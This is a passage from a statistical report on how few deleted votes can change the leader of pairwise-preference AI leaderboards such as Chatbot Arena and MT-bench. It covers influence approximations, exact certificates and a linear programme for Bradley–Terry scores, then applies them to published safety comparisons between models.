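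With more than two models, the earlier influence-score estimate uses the standard error s of the score gap instead of N. By this estimate, reversing a lead of z standard errors takes at least z/s deletions, or about 2z/s if the two leaders are evenly matched and have met often. Two deletions could reverse a lead of two standard errors only if s were at least 1, which is as imprecise as a gap estimated from four direct meetings. If s is 0.1 and two deletions reverse the ranking, the lead was at most 0.2 standard errors. So on any leaderboard with a reasonable amount of data, a reversal after two deletions implies a near tie.

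### The same argument in medicine

Medical researchers use a similar count, the fragility index. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change from "no event" to "event" to make a significant trial result non-significant. They have also had to ask how much information it adds beyond the p-value.

*The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, a review of 66 trials on premature babies, reports a rank correlation of −0.857 between the index and the p-value, so ranking the trials by either one gave nearly the same order. *The fragility index*, a review of 123 trials on head and neck cancer, reports a much weaker correlation of −0.367. This second correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and a third of those trials had an index of zero, which may explain part of the difference. In both reviews, larger trials tended to have a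 higher index, as the factor of √N would suggest.

*Reply* (2018), a response to comments on a medical study, cites Carter and colleagues' simulations of 60,000 trials, in which a higher fragility index, like a lower p-value, did not indicate a stronger effect. The number of removals needed to change a preference ranking has the same weakness because, unlike the removal fraction, it grows with the dataset.

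The count is still useful because readers can compare it with the number of observations that might be missing, which a p-value alone doesn't allow. In 42% of the trials on premature babies, more patients were lost to follow-up than it would have taken to erase the result's statistical significance. In 58% of the cancer trials, the number lost was at least as large as the count.

### Deleting votes at random

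Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of each dataset and refitted the scores, 100 times per dataset. The leader stayed first every time in eight of their nine rankings. In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, it stayed first in 77% of trials, and in 97% when they deleted only 0.1% of the votes.

A random 1% deletion would remove both of the votes that decide first place in only about 1 in 10,000 trials. Nearly all of the 23 changes of leader must therefore have come from deleting other votes, as expected in a near tie.

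Random deletions mostly cancel out because they remove wins from both models. For two evenly matched models, deleting a random share α of N comparisons typically shifts the lead by about √(αN) votes, while the worst deletion shifts it by αN. With 10,000 comparisons and α = 1%, the shifts are about 10 and 100 votes.

This gives a way to estimate how close the leaders were. After a random deletion, the leader's expected margin is (1 − α)d, with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)N). Dividing the first by the second gives

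chance that the leader stays first ≈ Φ(z√((1 − α)/α)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula is also approximately right with many models, because the influence scores sum to zero and their squares sum to the variance of the gap.

At α = 1%, the square root is about 10, so staying first in 77% of trials implies a z of about 0.07. At α = 0.1%, the square root is about 32, so staying first in 97% of trials implies a z of about 0.06. Both experiments therefore put Chatbot Arena's top two models less than a tenth of a standard error apart, which is too small a gap to call a lead.

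The same formula shows that the other eight results prove little. A lead of 0.3 standard errors would survive a random 1% deletion about 99.9% of the time, even though it is far too small to be evidence of a real difference. Staying first in all 100 trials is therefore good evidence only that a lead was larger than about 0.2 standard errors. An evaluator would have to delete half of the data at random to move the gap as much as drawing a new sample would.

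*DashArena*, the benchmark for interactive dashboards, includes a tougher random-deletion test. Its developers deleted 20 of the 120 tasks at random, 300 times, and GPT-5.5 came first every time. Yet GPT-5.5's confidence interval overlapped that of the human-made dashboards. The two results are compatible because a lead of only 1.3 standard errors would have about an even chance of surviving all 300 deletions.

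### Rankings built from confidence intervals

Arena has also published rankings that take sampling error into account. It estimates this error with the *bootstrap*, repeatedly drawing N comparisons at random from the original N, with duplicates allowed, and refitting the scores each time. A model's confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores. Its rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

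Huang and colleagues tested these rankings too. They counted a change whenever a model joined or left the group sharing first place.

| Ranking | Comparisons deleted to change the first-place group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 29 | 0.05% |
| Search Arena | 25 | 0.10% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 75 | 0.15% |
| Vision Arena | 125 | 0.42% |
| WebDev Arena | 160 | 1.5% |
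| MT-bench, model judge | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 2.7% |

(For the model-judged MT-bench, the paper prints 4.00%, but 40 of 2,400 comparisons is 1.67%.)

The Chatbot Arena count rises from 2 to 29, but the two counts measure different changes. The 29 deletions brought another model into the first-place group, which it could join without having the highest score. On Search Arena, the interval test took 25 deletions, compared with 61 for the test on scores alone, because making two intervals overlap can be easier than moving one model past another.

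Huang and colleagues report that one model was alone in first place on WebDev Arena until they deleted 160 votes. But they had already found 18 votes whose deletion gives another model a higher score, and a model can't be alone in first place if another outscores it. So 160 can't be the minimum, unless the two analyses used different data.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, counting a change only when the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval ended up above the higher-ranked model's. For each dataset, they tested one pair of adjacent models, the pair for which this reversal looked easiest. None of the pairs included the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, the pair ranked 22nd and 23rd. Deleting two comparisons reversed the order of their scores, and deleting 19 also separated their intervals.

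They report that the strict criterion took 13 times as many actions on average, which matches their results for reversing votes. For deletions alone, the ratio ranged from about 5 on MT-bench to 114 on WebDev Arena, and they found no strict reversal on the tennis data within their 5% limit. The ratios are large partly because the neighbours' scores were so close that one to four deletions changed their order in every dataset except MT-bench.

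The two studies' counts measure different things. Huang and colleagues' 29 deletions changed which models were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues' 19 deletions produced a statistically clear reversal much further down the ranking.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fragility they found does not come from ignoring statistical uncertainty. That seems too strong for Chatbot Arena. Its top two models were only 0.07 standard errors apart, so they must have shared first place from the start, and the confidence intervals already showed that neither was a clear winner. MT-bench is closer to a real test of whether statistical uncertainty explains the fragility. Its leader won 62.75% of its decided contests with the runner-up. If the two met about as often as the average pair, that lead was roughly 3.4 standard errors. Reversing it required removing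 2.7% of the data. The clearest published case of a very small removal reversing a significant result is still the Oregon health insurance study, where removing 0.66% of the responses reversed the result for one of the health measures.

### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is also a crude way to compare them. Error in measuring the reference model shifts all the other models' scores together, so it widens their intervals but doesn't affect the difference between any two of them.

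In the earlier example with three models and 100 meetings per pair, C is the reference. A's and B's scores each have a standard error of 0.25, while the gap between them has a standard error of 0.18. The two 95% intervals would stop overlapping only when the gap reached about 0.99, but a 95% interval for the gap itself would exclude zero once the gap reached about 0.36. A developer who relies on overlap could therefore call two models equally safe when the data clearly favour one of them. It is better to record the gap between the models in every bootstrap sample and report an interval for it.

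Comparing every pair in a large ranking can also produce false differences. If all the models in Chatbot Arena were equal and an analyst tested each of the 2,016 pairs at the 5% level, about 100 pairs would look different by chance. The simplest correction, which divides the 5% among all the pairs, requires a gap of about 4.2 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues mention two newer methods that deal with the whole ranking at once, rank sets and confidence diagrams. A rank set lists all the positions that a model could plausibly hold, and Chatzi and colleagues (2024) construct these sets so that together they contain the true ranking with a chosen probability. A confidence diagram, developed by Wang and colleagues, shows which models can be ranked above which others from the data and leaves the remaining pairs unordered. A developer choosing one model can look at those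 whose rank sets include first place and, if there are several, choose among them on other grounds, such as cost.

### Votes that are not independent

An ordinary bootstrap treats the comparisons as independent draws from one population. Huang and colleagues point out that real preference data often violate this assumption, because the same person may judge several prompts and the prompts may be a skewed selection. The intervals are then usually too narrow.

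Suppose the result of 547 to 453 came from 50 judges who made 20 comparisons each, and any two votes by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the lead is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what independent votes would give. The standard error is 1.7 times as large, so the same lead equals about 1.7 standard errors instead of 3.0 and is no longer significant at the usual level.

The remedy is to resample whole groups of comparisons. *DashArena* resamples complete tasks, which keeps all the comparisons on a task together. An evaluator can do the same with judges if the data record who made each comparison. When there are few judges and few prompts, the evaluator should check both, since resampling only one can miss variation in the other.

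The removal count is 95 whether or not the votes are independent, because it is calculated from the dataset without a sampling model. When votes are grouped by judge, though, it may make more sense to remove whole judges than single votes. In this example, removing any four judges could not reverse the order, because together they made only 80 comparisons. Removing five could reverse it if nearly all of their votes went to the leader.

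Because the removal test has no sampling model, it gives no probability. It can show that a result depends on 95 particular votes, but not how likely those votes are to be wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig's test gives a p-value, but only by assuming random sampling, and that p-value is not the probability that the observations are mistaken.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the developer is worried about. A developer who wants to know whether a new batch of similar prompts and judges would favour the same model needs a confidence interval for the score gap, computed by resampling prompts or judges. Deleting 1% of comparisons at random changes the data too little to answer that question. But even a very narrow interval applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled, and, as Huang and colleagues note, the tasks behind a ranking are rarely a perfect random sample of future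 ones. A developer who expects users' requests to differ somewhat from the test prompts, or suspects that some votes are bad, should also look at the removal fraction.

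## Proving that no small removal changes the leader

Suppose an evaluator searches 3,000 comparisons for a flipping set of 30, and the leader stays first after every refit. With ten models, the search has tried only nine of the roughly 10⁷² sets of that size, one for each rival. The result is reassuring only if influence scores reliably identify the worst set, and they don't always. In WebDev Arena, one search needed 179 deletions to change the leader where another had needed 18, though the two may have used different data. Huang and colleagues name masking as a main reason their search can miss flipping sets.

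### How influential points hide one another

A regression with 23 points is enough to show masking. Ten points are at (1, −1), ten at (−1, 1), two at (10, 10), and one at (1, 16). The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of Σxy/Σx², which is 196/221, or about 0.89. Deleting the two points at (10, 10) reverses the sign of the slope, which becomes −4/21, or about −0.19.

The AMIP search misses this. The stray point has an influence score of 0.068 and each far point has 0.051, so with two deletions allowed, the method removes the stray point and one far point. The refitted slope is 0.67, still positive, so the search finds no sign change. Neither far point looks important alone because when one is removed, the other keeps the line almost where it was.

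Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out how strong this effect can be in least-squares regression. It depends on each point's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the point pulls the line towards itself. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a point, then

(effect of deleting all c copies) / (effect of deleting one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

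For the far points, h is 100/221, or 0.45, and c is 2, so deleting both has 11.5 times the effect of deleting one. This ratio grows without bound as h approaches 1/c.

They also describe the opposite problem, cancellation. Two points may each raise an estimate when deleted alone, yet deleting both raises it less than deleting one of them. A method that adds up the separate effects will then choose a pair that is worse than a single point. Influence scores can also rank even single points in the wrong order, because they leave out a factor of 1/(1 − h) and so understate the effect of high-leverage points most.

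The usual searches can fail even on data that isn't contrived. In *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues looked for ordinary situations in which removing less than about 1% of the data reverses the sign of a slope, but these searches fail to find such a removal. In one simulation, 1,000 points follow a downward trend and ten more sit far to the right. The fitted slope is 0.52 with all the points and −0.99 without those ten. AMIP instead removed a mixture of ordinary and distant points, and the slope stayed positive.

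AMIP also missed sign-reversing deletions in real data. In a regression relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 measurements from mouse brains, deleting 172 measurements, or 0.26%, changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. AMIP failed to reverse the sign even when allowed 656 deletions. In a sample of 340 house sales in Ames, Iowa, three houses with swimming pools determine whether a larger pool goes with a higher or a lower price, and AMIP missed them. A scatter plot would have exposed the problem in both cases, because the points responsible had very high leverage.

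### Better searches

One improvement is to add up one-step Newton scores. These include the factor 1/(1 − h), and in least squares they give the exact effect of deleting each point alone. A further improvement is greedy removal, which deletes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every score, and repeats. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, recalculating found sets that did more damage than those from a single ranking, at every set size they tried. But a greedy search can't undo a deletion, so it misses the most influential set if that set doesn't include the most influential single point.

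Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact method for some regressions. Deleting a set S changes a slope by exactly W(S)/G(S), the formula behind their test for excessive influence. Here W(S) is the sum of xr over the deleted points, and G(S) is the sum of x² over the remaining ones. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, scores every point by xr + ηx², and calculates the ratio for the k points with the highest scores. That ratio becomes the new guess, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the set no longer changes.

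The final set has the highest ratio of any set of its size. Choosing the k highest scores maximises W − ηG, and at the end that maximum is zero. A set of that size with a ratio above η would have a positive W − ηG, so no such set exists.

Adding a third far point at (10, 10) to the example makes the methods give different results. Three deletions can still bring the slope down to −0.19, but deleting the stray point now has the largest effect of any single deletion, even after the leverage correction. The table gives the slope after each method's deletions.

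| Method | Two far points, two deletions | Three far points, three deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sum of one-step Newton corrections | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Greedy removal with refits | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm | −0.19 | −0.19 |

With three far points, the exact algorithm starts at η = 0 and picks the stray point and two far points, which gives a ratio of 0.26. At η = 0.26, each far point scores 33 and the stray point scores 15, so the second round picks all three far points. The third round picks them again.

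Greedy removal reverses the sign after four deletions, only one more than necessary. An analyst would probably worry about as much if four points decided a result as if three did. Huang, Burt and colleagues judge methods by this looser standard, and greedy removal with exact single-point effects passed all their tests. They could make it fail only with deliberately constructed data. On 75,000 simulated observations with 50 explanatory variables, greedy removal took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP.

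Konrad and Kuschnig found that the greedy search made a more serious error on data from the microcredit trial in Mongolia. An early choice led it away from the best set of households to remove, and the gap between its sets and the best ones kept growing as more households were removed. Konrad and Kuschnig's own algorithm took under 0.2 seconds to find the best 100,000 deletions out of a million.

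An exact maximum can also prove that no removal of a given size reverses a result. In the example with two far points, deleting any one point lowers the slope by at most 0.09, so no single deletion can reverse a slope of 0.89. The method covers only one coefficient at a time, and any adjustment for other variables has to stay fixed when observations are removed. Konrad and Kuschnig write that more general estimators may need approximations. Bradley–Terry scores are in this group because no simple ratio describes how they change when a comparison is deleted.

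### How accurate the approximations are for logistic regression

A Bradley–Terry example shows how much the approximations can differ. Suppose two groups of models are connected only by ten comparisons between one evenly matched pair, with five wins each, and an evaluator deletes four of one model's wins. That leaves one win and five losses, so the gap between the groups moves by ln 5, or 1.61. Adding the four influence scores gives an estimate of 0.80, and adding the one-step Newton corrections gives 0.89. A joint Newton step, which recalculates the matrix H without all four comparisons, gives 1.33.

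Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculated how such errors grow. Their Newton step is the joint kind. With n observations, d free parameters and k deletions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the errors in logistic regression have these sizes:

| | Random set | Most damaging set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step compared with the refit | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
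| Influence sum compared with the Newton step | (√(k³d) + √(kd³))/n² | (k² + √(kd³))/n² |

When the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of deletions k, the influence sum's error is about √(d/k) times the Newton step's. Chatbot Arena's 64 models have 63 free scores, so for a two-vote deletion that factor would be between five and six. When k is much larger than d, both errors for the most damaging set grow like k², so they are of the same order of magnitude. This applies to MT-bench, which has five free scores and a set of 92 comparisons whose removal changes the leader.

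The k² term appears even with only two models. Deleting k of the leader's w wins narrows the gap by ln(w/(w − k)). The influence sum for this change is k/w, which is too small by about k²/(2w²).

These rates assume that each observation's features are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that k and d are both much smaller than √n. Rubinstein and Hopkins call this a toy model and write that "the goal is not to model real data". Leaderboard data don't fit the first assumption, because each row has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, and some pairs meet far more often than others. MT-bench also fails the second, because its 92 deletions exceed √3,355, which is about 58. The rates hold only with high probability over datasets, so a particular leaderboard could be an exception.

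Their more general theorem does not assume normal features, but it requires the log-likelihood of the remaining data to be strongly curved near the end of the Newton step and the curvature to change only slowly along the step. For a convex problem such as Bradley–Terry, the step then ends close to the refitted scores. An evaluator could check these conditions for one chosen deletion, but could instead just refit the model. A certificate would need an error bound covering every deletion of a given size. The conditions are also likely to fail where masking is worst, when the ranking depends on a few comparisons and deleting them removes most of the curvature.

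### Certificates for least squares

Researchers have produced certificates for ordinary regression. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) allows an observation to be partially deleted by giving it any weight between 0 and 1. This can lower the minimum number of deletions but not raise it, so a lower bound for partial deletions also holds for whole ones.

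They then choose the new coefficients first, setting the one of interest to zero, and look for the smallest deletion that produces them, rather than choosing deletions and finding the coefficients that result. Once the coefficients are fixed, the least-squares equations are linear in the observations' weights. Finding the smallest deletion is therefore a linear programme, in which a linear total is minimised under linear constraints, and computers can solve it quickly and exactly. They still have to search over the other coefficients.

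Trying a grid of coefficients gives upper bounds only, since a smaller deletion could lie between two grid points. For lower bounds, Moitra and Rohatgi divide the space of coefficients into regions and bound the deletion needed anywhere in each. In a regression of Boston house prices on three variables, the known searches needed 38 to 40 of 506 districts to cancel the effect of zoning for large lots. The lower bound was 22.4, which proves that no 22 districts would do it. With a different pair of variables, greedy removal deleted 90% of the data before the zoning effect disappeared, although deleting 27% was enough. (That is far beyond the 1% at which Huang, Burt and colleagues tested it.)

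The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some such growth is unavoidable for any exact method that works on every dataset. Their bounds cover at most three variables.

Freund and Hopkins gave the problem to commercial optimisation software, which repeatedly splits the possibilities into regions and bounds each one. On 94% of the two-variable Boston regressions, the upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other. They also solved all seven microcredit trials exactly. These are easy because the result is the average profit of people with access to loans minus the average profit of people without. For a given number of deletions from each group, deleting the highest profits from the first and the lowest from the second lowers the result most. Trying every split of k deletions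 between the groups takes k + 1 calculations.

Freund and Hopkins found published studies that had treated a failed search for a small removal as proof that none exists. Eubank and Fresh, studying incarceration in the American South, used an AMIP search to report that at least 19% of their data would have to be removed to change the outcome. Freund and Hopkins found a set of less than 6% whose removal changes it. They could not prove any useful lower bound on the removal needed for this 48-variable regression.

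Rubinstein and Hopkins's earlier work on least squares made certificates possible at that scale. They split the effect of a deletion into a sum of influence scores, which they maximise exactly by sorting the scores, and a remainder, which they bound for all sets of the same size at once. A second version of the method handles the yes-or-no variables that economists use to mark countries or villages. These variables are difficult because deleting every observation from one small category leaves its coefficient undefined. The table shows how many deletions reverse the sign of the result in several of their examples.

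| Regression | Observations | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and growth figures | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Progresa, neighbours, first period tested | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa, neighbours, last period | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Progresa, recipients, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

(The samples differ slightly from those that Broderick and colleagues used, so some of the counts do too.)

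In the second row, the smallest removal that reverses the result is exactly five households. The result for Progresa's recipients, the most durable in the earlier tests, is now proven to survive the removal of any 1% of the households, since reversing it takes at least 1.7%. The size of the smallest removal that would reverse the Medicaid result is still uncertain by a factor of almost four. Each of these certificates took less than ten minutes to compute on one processor core, though the largest needed about 50 gigabytes of memory.

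A theorem about typical datasets gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate for a specific dataset. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove that if observations are independent and extreme values are rare, the largest change from deleting k of n observations shrinks to zero as n grows, as long as k/n does too. If k stays a fixed share of n, the change does not vanish, which agrees with Broderick and colleagues' theory.

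They attribute the fragility of Progresa's results to extreme outcomes, some more than 20 standard deviations above average, and the fragility of the growth study's results to related observations from a few countries and years. When they used a regression method that limits the influence of extreme outcomes, reversing the Progresa results took roughly two to six times as many deletions. Pairwise comparisons have no extreme outcomes, but many comparisons from one judge can be related, which can cause the same problem as in the growth study.

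### Exact answers for preference rankings

A brief search found no published certificate for logistic regression or Bradley–Terry rankings. Rubinstein and Hopkins give certificates only for least squares, and describe this work as a step towards logistic regression and other more complex models. Their 2026 results on logistic regression concern the accuracy of approximations. This report therefore derives the certificates below for preference rankings, and nobody appears to have tested them on data beyond the small examples.

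If an evaluator ranks models by their plain win rates, counting is enough to prove that no small removal changes the leader. For each rival, the evaluator first deletes the leader's wins over that rival, because each deletion lowers the leader's rate and raises the rival's. If those wins run out, the evaluator tries every split of the remaining deletions between the leader's other wins and the rival's other losses. In the earlier example with three models, A won 141 of 200 comparisons and B won 139 of 200. Deleting two of A's wins over B leaves both with 139 wins out of 198, and no other pair of deletions does better for B, so it takes a third deletion to put B ahead.

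Bradley–Terry scores also depend on comparisons between other models, but it is still possible to check every very small deletion. Comparisons with the same pair and result have the same effect on the scores, so only the number deleted of each kind matters. With M models there are M(M − 1) kinds of win and half as many kinds of tie. For the 64 models in Chatbot Arena, at most 6,048 refits would therefore show whether deleting a single vote can change the leader. With six models there are 45 kinds, and about 1.9 million refits would cover every possible deletion of five comparisons. For larger deletions, the number of refits soon becomes too large to check them all.

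### A linear programme for Bradley–Terry scores

Moitra and Rohatgi's reversal of the problem works here as well. Leaving ties aside, let nᵢⱼ be the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, and mᵢⱼ the number of those comparisons that remain after the deletion, so that mᵢⱼ lies between 0 and nᵢⱼ. Scores fit the remaining data when each model's wins equal its expected wins:

Σⱼ mᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ) pᵢⱼ for every model *i*

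Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* beats *j*, which depends only on their scores. Once the scores are fixed, every pᵢⱼ is a constant, so the equations are linear in the mᵢⱼ. Finding the smallest deletion that produces those scores is then a linear programme with at most M(M − 1) unknowns, however many comparisons there are.

The evaluator only has to consider scores at which the leader and the rival are tied. As the weights of any flipping set are lowered gradually from 1 to 0, the scores change continuously. The leader starts ahead and ends behind, so the two must tie at some point before the deletion is complete. Every flipping set is therefore larger than the smallest partial deletion that produces a tie. Setting both tied scores to zero leaves M − 2 scores free.

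This argument needs care if a deletion leaves some scores infinite or undefined. That can happen only if some group of models no longer has any wins over the rest. Finding the smallest deletion that causes this is a standard minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. If fewer comparisons are removed, every refit has finite scores.

With two models there are no free scores, and the linear programme gives the difference in wins. If one model has 520 wins and the other has 480, the difference is 40, so changing the leader requires removing at least 41 comparisons, as before.

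With more models, subtracting the rival's equation from the leader's gives a shortcut. Suppose the two have faced each of the other models equally often. When their scores are tied, they have the same chance against every opponent, so their expected wins on the full data are equal, whatever the free scores are. Their actual wins differ by D, which the deletion has to remove. Deleting one of the leader's wins over the rival reduces the difference by 1. Deleting a leader's win over a third model, or a rival's loss to one, reduces it by a probability, which is less than 1. Deleting a comparison between two other models doesn't change it. A tie therefore takes at least D deletions, and a flipping set has at least D + 1 comparisons.

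If the leader has beaten the rival directly at least D + 1 times, deleting D + 1 of those wins reverses the order, so the bound is exact. In the example with A, B and C, D is 2, and the smallest set of comparisons whose removal reverses the order has three. The argument still holds when there are ties if each tie counts as half a win.

For a developer with a few candidate models, this makes a certificate very easy to obtain. Suppose each pair of six models is compared 100 times, for 1,500 comparisons in all, and the leader has 300 wins to the runner-up's 280. No deletion of 20 comparisons can put another model in front. Deleting 21 of the leader's wins over the runner-up, or 1.4% of the data, puts the runner-up first, provided the leader won at least 21 of their direct meetings. The evaluator only needs to have planned equal numbers of comparisons and kept them equal.

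With uneven pairing, the leader may have more wins because it had more chances to win. The evaluator can still get a valid but crude bound by subtracting from D every extra meeting the leader had with a third model, compared with the runner-up. In this example, if the leader were still ahead by 20 wins but had met one weak model ten more times than the runner-up had, the bound would fall from 20 to 10. On a leaderboard where some models have thousands more comparisons than others, the bound would usually be negative and therefore useless.

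The full linear programme can give a better lower bound on the number of deletions, but the evaluator has to search over the free scores. The smallest value over all of them is a valid bound. A grid search can miss that minimum and give a bound that is too high, as in least squares.

To close the gaps, the evaluator can divide the possible values of the free scores into boxes. Within a box, each pᵢⱼ lies between two known limits, so the expected wins (mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ)pᵢⱼ lie between those limits multiplied by mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ. Treating the expected wins as new unknowns within that range keeps the problem linear, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum in the box. If the bound is below k, the evaluator splits the box and tries again. When every box has a bound of at least k, no deletion of k comparisons puts that rival in front, and the evaluator repeats the process for the other rivals.

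This looks feasible for six models. They have four free scores, so dividing each score into 20 intervals gives 160,000 boxes, each requiring one small linear programme per rival. Many boxes could be much larger, which would reduce that number. MT-bench would be a natural first test because it has six models and a known flipping set of 92 comparisons. With 60 models and 58 free scores, the same division would produce about 3 × 10⁷⁵ boxes. Clever splitting would avoid most of them, but the derivation does not guarantee that it would avoid enough.

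## Which safety evaluations rest on pairwise preferences, and how close their results are

Developers ask people which of two models gave the safer answer, but few such tests are public. Most compare two or three models as one part of a longer safety review, and the winner usually leads by far more than a handful of votes. The main exception is a test in which two OpenAI models finished almost level. Only one public leaderboard of many models appears to include safety votes, and its judges called 65% of those comparisons a tie.

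### Red teamers' votes at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a *system card* with each major model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. The *o1 System Card* (2024) compares the safety of o1 with that of the older GPT-4o. *Red teamers*, people who try to get harmful answers out of a model, chatted with both models at once without knowing which was which. They then marked one model as less safe, both as equally safe, or the result as unknown. OpenAI counted only conversations in which the red teamer saw at least one unsafe answer. Red teamers rated o1 safer in 59.75% of these conversations, GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and the two equally safe in 11.76%.

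OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but the removal fraction doesn't depend on it. In every 10,000 conversations, o1 would have 5,975 wins to GPT-4o's 2,848, a lead of 3,127. Reversing the result would therefore take the removal of 3,128 o1 wins, or 31% of the conversations. The fraction would be smaller if OpenAI had also kept the conversations in which both models seemed safe. If there were another 10,000 of those, the same 3,128 removals would be 16% of the data.

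OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, describes a similar test with three models and three groups of judges: the red teamers who wrote the prompts, other red teamers, and a data-labelling company. OpenAI fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the ratings. Both o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4o, with win rates between 72% and 83%, but they were nearly level with each other.

| Judges | o3-mini's win rate over o1 | Share to remove, by the two-model rule | Estimated number to remove |
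|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the prompts | 51.9% ± 3.8 | 3.8% | 25 |
| Other red teamers | 50.4% ± 0.6 | 0.8% | 210 |
| Data-labelling company | 49.9% ± 2.6 | 0.2% | 3 |

The last column uses the earlier estimate for evenly matched leaders, 2g/s² deletions, which needs only the score gap g and its standard error s. In the first row, g is ln(51.9/48.1), or 0.076. The interval of ±3.8 points implies a standard error of 1.94 points in the win rate, which is 0.078 in the score. The estimate is therefore 2 × 0.076/0.078², or 25. The estimates in this column are rough because OpenAI rounded its percentages, and they assume OpenAI treated the ratings as independent when it computed its intervals.

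In OpenAI's ratings, o1 leads o3-mini by less than a tenth of a standard error, about as close as the top two models in Chatbot Arena. Removing about three ratings would probably put o3-mini first. OpenAI correctly called the two models comparable. The results also depended on who judged. Red teamers who wrote the prompts preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o 73.3% of the time, while the other red teamers preferred it 83.1% of the time, a difference well outside both intervals.

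OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a comparison of GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on planning violent attacks. Twenty-five red teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. Reversing that result would require removing about 30% of the ratings, all of them favouring GPT-5. An interval that narrow would need about 4,450 independent ratings (1.96² × 0.651 × 0.349/0.014²), so roughly 1,340 would have to be removed. The true number could be quite different, because OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and by user, and 25 people's ratings are unlikely to be fully independent.

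o1's lead over GPT-4o was about the same size as GPT-5's lead over o3, with removal fractions of 31% and 30%. The two cards report Cohen's h, a measure of effect size, as 0.319 for o1's lead and 0.61 for GPT-5's. The usual formula reproduces the GPT-5 figure but gives 0.64 when applied to o1's shares of wins and losses.

### A public leaderboard with a safety vote

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, runs the HUMAINE leaderboard. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the study behind it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie on each of five dimensions, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

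That dimension covers the reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety of a model's behaviour. A participant could therefore vote for a model because it got its facts right. Petrova and colleagues combined these qualities because people's ratings of them tended to rise and fall together in a pilot study.

Petrova and colleagues collected 119,890 judgements, or about 23,980 for each dimension. Participants called a tie in 65% of the safety comparisons, which leaves about 8,400 with a winner. Only 10% of judgements about the overall winner were ties. The researchers suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may seldom test their safety. The second explanation seems likely to account for many of the ties, because people mostly asked for information, and sport and cooking were among the most common subjects. The researchers recommend testing safety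 with conversations designed for the purpose, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five dimensions. Petrova and colleagues give a 95.6% probability that it is the best model overall, but they don't give an equivalent probability for safety or the safety scores needed to calculate its lead over second place. Other models' positions varied more across the dimensions. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second for how smoothly it interacted and 12th for safety.

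Even without the scores, we can estimate how few votes might separate the two leaders. Twenty-eight models form 378 pairs, so an average pair was compared about 63 times, with about 22 decided safety comparisons. Suppose the leader won 13 of those and the runner-up won nine, and both did equally well against everyone else. Removing five of the leader's wins, or 0.02% of the safety votes, would then reverse their order. The number needed could be higher, because the software that paired the models favoured pairs whose outcome was uncertain, so the two leaders may have been compared more often than average.

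### When judges choose the better answer

Some evaluators treat a vote for the better answer as evidence of safety, especially when the judges are experts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians who compared 13 models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated each answer's harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, and a rating of −1 or lower counted as a failure.

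OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B came first, with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.82 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Gemini 2.5 Flash was second with 0.73 (0.65 to 0.82). If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.063. By the same estimate as before, removing about 45 votes, or 0.17%, would reverse their order.

But GPT-OSS would not have been the safer choice even with a more durable lead. Clinicians gave failing harmlessness ratings to 18.0% of its answers, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for the third-placed model, DeepSeek-Chat. The models did not all answer the same questions, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that the model clinicians preferred most could have a high rate of harmful answers.

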